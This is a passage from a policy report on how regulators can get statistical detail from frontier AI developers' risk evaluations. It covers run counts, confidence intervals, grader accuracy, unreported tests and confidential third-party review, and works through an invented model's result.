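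California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new model. It has no clause on sample sizes, repeated runs or intervals. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a score is not false merely because it lacks an interval.

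New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A duty to publish test results does not by itself cover run counts or intervals. Before relying on the RAISE Act or Illinois' SB 315 to obtain either, a regulator should check whether the enacted text has a clause on evaluation methods and when that clause applies.

### The wording of the voluntary standards

STREAM (McCaslin et al.) has the most precise wording on chance error. To meet the minimum for criterion 4.ii, a report must give "an appropriate measure of statistical uncertainty" beside the summary statistics, such as a confidence interval or a standard error. An interval must state its confidence level. For full credit, the report must also specify "the number of evaluation runs per model included for the statistics reported" and give the uncertainty in text, a table or a clearly labelled graph.

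A report therefore misses the minimum if it gives the number of runs but no measure of uncertainty, and it gets half a point if it gives an interval but not the number of runs. Neither level requires the developer to explain what the interval covers, so a developer could get full credit for an interval that reflects only the variation between runs. McCaslin and colleagues do encourage an explanation if the measure is unusual.

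Other criteria require a report to state the number of test items and, for full credit, how the developer chose them if it used only part of a longer test. Full credit for elicitation requires reporting sampling settings, such as temperature, and limits, such as the maximum number of tokens. This information must be in the model report itself so that readers don't have to look for it in a separate benchmark paper.

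Canada's AI safety institute goes further on intervals. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, its guidance on the website of the federal innovation ministry (ISED), proposes that "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals". In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson formula. The guidance is part of a series by members of an international network of government bodies that test AI, with companion posts from the EU AI Office's safety unit and the French and Singaporean institutes.

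The Canadian guidance also asks evaluators to state the model version, temperature and system prompt, and to say how far people checked any automated scoring. It treats the interval as applying to similar questions, not just the 100 in the test, so it is more specific than STREAM about what an interval should cover. The guidance isn't binding, and it says that expectations should be proportionate to the risk of the system. That principle supports asking for all these details when the claim is that a model is below a dangerous capability threshold.

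### Seven requests, in order

A regulator who has only a system card can make the following requests, listed in order of how much each lets the regulator work out alone.

1. Item-level results. The developer sends a spreadsheet with one row for each run of each item, containing a code for the item, a code for its group (such as the laboratory protocol it concerns) and the result. The file needs no question text, and ten runs of a 322-question test take 3,220 rows. With it, a regulator can calculate an interval, allow for related questions and compare two models item by item. For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna, the file would settle whether the 4-point gap in refusal rates is significant.

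2. Run counts. The developer states how many runs it started, how many finished and why it excluded any. This settles how much a clean result is worth. By the rule of three, no failures in 60 independent runs limits the failure rate to 5%, and none in 6,000 limits it to 0.05%. The reasons for exclusion show whether the developer dropped runs because of a broken server or because the model stalled.

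3. Interval method. The developer gives the confidence level, the formula, and whether the interval covers the choice of items, the variation between runs or both. This settles which of the two kinds of accuracy defined by NIST the interval describes, and whether it allows for related questions.

4. Settings. The developer lists the temperature, reasoning effort, limits, tools, attempts per item and the rule for combining answers, for the new model and for any older model in the comparison. This shows whether a change in score could come from a change in set-up. The number of runs that hit a limit is also useful. If 12% of runs failed because they reached the token limit, a capability score could be up to 12 points too low for that reason alone.

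5. Snapshots tested. The developer identifies the snapshot behind each result, its safeguards and how it differs from the released model. This settles whether the score describes the model that people can use. If the developer tested only an earlier snapshot, STREAM's full credit requires an estimate of the difference in capability. Running one test on both versions would provide such an estimate.

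6. Tests run but not reported. The developer lists every evaluation it started in that risk area, with dates and a reason for each omission. This settles whether the published results are a selection. Suppose a developer runs three equally good versions of a test, each with a standard error of 5 points, and reports only the lowest score. That score will on average be about 4 points below the model's true level, and the interval around it will not show the selection.

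7. Grader accuracy. The developer has people check a random sample of the answers that the grader passed and another of those it failed, and reports each result separately. This settles how large the scoring errors are and in which direction they push the score. A single agreement figure can hide a useless grader. If 2% of answers are unsafe, a grader that marks every answer "safe" agrees with human reviewers 98% of the time and finds none of the unsafe ones. Cohen's kappa, an agreement statistic that corrects for chance, would be zero for that grader.

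A regulator that can get only one of these should request the item-level file, because it also contains the run counts for completed runs and lets the regulator choose its own interval method. For a test with tens of thousands of runs and a few flagged cases, grader accuracy is the better first request, because the chance error is small compared with the number of failures the grader may have missed.

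The Code and STREAM support some of these requests better than others.

| Request | Basis in the EU Code's safety chapter | Basis in STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Item-level results | All relevant results, plus random samples of outputs; item scores not named | Number of items only |
| Run counts | Re-running tests, as an example of internal validity | Required for full credit |
| Interval method | Significance and power, as examples | A measure of uncertainty and its confidence level; method not required |
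| Settings | Description of how the developer elicited the model's abilities | Required for full credit |
| Snapshots tested | Description of versions and how scores compare between them | Required at the minimum |
| Tests run but not reported | All results relevant to systemic risk | Only whether the developer tried major variations of a reported test |
| Grader accuracy | Description of scoring; agreement between human graders, as an example | Whether the developer checked the grader, with an agreement statistic for full credit |

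The Code gives the fullest basis for asking about unreported tests, but only the AI Office can use it. Regulators elsewhere can still make the request, and if the developer refuses, they will know they can't rule out selective reporting.

### One invented result, reported barely and in full

Suppose a company releases a model called Calder 3. Its system card contains this sentence:

> Calder 3 scored 58% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, below the 70% level of concern.

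A full disclosure of the same result could read:

> Calder 3 answered correctly in 348 of 600 attempts (58.0%) on a private test of laboratory troubleshooting. The test has 120 short-answer questions, three on each of 40 protocols, and the model attempted each question five times. The five runs scored between 55.0% and 61.7%. The 95% confidence interval is 48% to 68%, which accounts for both the choice of protocols and the variation between runs. Two attempts at the same question gave different results 16% of the time. The developer fixed the 70% level before the test. The model refused 30 attempts, which count as wrong. Counting them as correct gives 63.0% (interval 54% to 72%). The developer tested the released snapshot at temperature 1 and maximum reasoning effort, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, no tools and content filters off. All 600 attempts finished, four of them at the token limit.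 Another model graded the answers. Biologists checked a sample that excluded refusals, and agreed with the grader on 71 of 75 answers it had passed and 66 of 75 it had failed. An earlier snapshot scored 60%. The developer abandoned a multiple-choice version after finding its questions in the training data.

The second version takes about 200 words and changes the conclusion. The short version suggests that the model is well below the level of concern. But when refusals count as correct, the upper end of the interval is 72%, so the model would not pass the upper-limit rule, which requires the whole interval to be below the threshold.

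The disclosure also shows which further tests would help. Running a helpful-only version would show how many of the refused questions the model can answer. Writing more questions would narrow the interval. If the score stayed at 63%, the developer would need a little over 70 protocols to bring the upper limit below 70%. Running the same 120 questions another five times would hardly change the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of protocols.

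Correcting for the grader's errors raises the score only slightly, from 58% to about 59%. The grader wrongly passed 4 of the 75 answers in one sample and wrongly failed 9 of the 75 in the other, and the correction applies those rates to all the answers. If the developer had published only the 91% agreement rate, a reader could not have told whether the errors raised the score, lowered it or cancelled out.

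The interval method matters more. An interval based only on the spread between the five runs would be about 55% to 61%, less than a third as wide as the one in the disclosure. It would earn full credit on STREAM's criterion 4.ii, but would give a false impression of safety when compared with a 70% threshold for a general skill.

### Objections to asking for error bars

Most of the requests need no new runs, which matters because developers can object that repeated runs of agent tests are too expensive. One run may take hours of computing, and a test may have hundreds of tasks. A developer that has run each task once can already publish the number of tasks, the score and an interval for generalized accuracy. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM so that it would mostly require developers to describe what they already do, and they found that they could satisfy many criteria in a few sentences.

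Developers can often measure run-to-run variation by repeating only a sample of tasks. If a developer reruns 30 randomly chosen tasks and the result changes on 5 of them, the 95% interval for the rate of disagreement is about 7% to 34%. If it changes on 15, the interval is 33% to 67%. This measurement is rough, but it can distinguish a mostly consistent model from a very erratic one. Rerunning 30 tasks adds 10% to the cost of a 300-task test. Signatories of the EU Code have already agreed to give their evaluation teams enough computing power for re-runs.

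The objection is stronger for a few very long tests, such as an attack on a whole simulated network. If a developer can run such a test only three times, it should report three runs and claim only what they support.

Security is a better reason for withholding some details. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, sorts information from biological tests into three groups: public, shared within trusted networks, and private. The public group includes high-level findings and study limitations, including statistical power. The industry's own scheme therefore treats this kind of statistical detail as generally safe to publish.

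More sensitive information includes the test questions, specific weaknesses and the methods for getting the best performance from a model. The Frontier Model Forum reports that experts disagree about that last category. It suggests that developers could publish the effort they spent, such as the number of hours, without the method. An attack success rate can also be sensitive if attackers can use it to learn which technique works best. A developer can omit the techniques' names and still publish the totals and the intervals.

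Some experts the forum consulted argue for more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the claim is true, the results reveal little that an attacker could use. Security is therefore a weak reason to omit the sample size in these cases, where a regulator most needs it.

Intervals can also give false precision, as the narrow interval for Calder 3 does. The same problem arises when a developer ignores that some questions are related or chooses unrepresentative ones. A reader may also treat the limits as exact and see an important difference between upper limits of 69.8% and 70.2%. These are reasons to state what the interval covers and to round it to whole numbers. Removing the interval makes the problem worse, because 58% alone looks more exact than a range.

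The most serious objection is that systematic error is often larger than chance error. On OpenAI's test of tacit laboratory knowledge, the choice of how to treat refusals changed Astra's score by about twice the distance its interval extends on either side. A regulator who received only the interval, even a perfect one, would have missed the main source of uncertainty.

However, testers find systematic error partly by measuring chance error. On 322 questions, the 15-point drop in o3's virology score under SecureBio's answer format was much larger than chance would explain. On a 33-question test, chance alone could make two scores near 50% from separate sets of questions differ by up to 24 points, so testers could have missed the effect of the format. Without an interval, a tester can't tell whether a gap between two set-ups is real, although the interval doesn't correct a bias. ISED accordingly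 asks for both intervals and information on the error that automated scoring introduces.

### Disclosure in confidence

When a developer has good reason not to publish a detail, an independent body can check it. Under STREAM, a report loses no credit for a withheld detail if it includes a statement from a third party, such as a government AI safety institute, that has received the detail. ISED similarly distinguishes between what evaluators tell the public, what they share with trusted bodies such as governments, and what they tell the developer.

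The value of a statement depends on what the third party did. "An independent institute reviewed our evaluations" tells a regulator almost nothing. For Calder 3, a useful version could read:

> The institute received all 600 results and recalculated the interval, which matched. It read 60 of the 120 questions and judged 52 relevant to the stated threat. It did not rerun the model or check for unreported tests. The developer paid the institute's costs.

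A regulator who reads this knows that the arithmetic is right, that about one in eight sampled questions may be off-target, and that selective reporting is still possible. The last sentence matters because the institute may depend on the developer for money or access.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors get secure access to confidential information and check a company's safety claims. The public would receive a summary or redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full one. The auditors could choose their own metrics instead of checking only the company's, which would help with the problem of unreported tests. They would list the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse if the company changed the model so much that those conditions no longer held.

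The proposal has four levels of assurance, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. For now, a third party can confirm what it received and calculated, but the company could still have withheld a test.

Some evidence may be too dangerous to share even in confidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a rule for such evidence in research papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Researchers could still mention the result as context, but they could not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release. A regulator could apply the same rule to a system card and ask the developer to support the claim with a different test.
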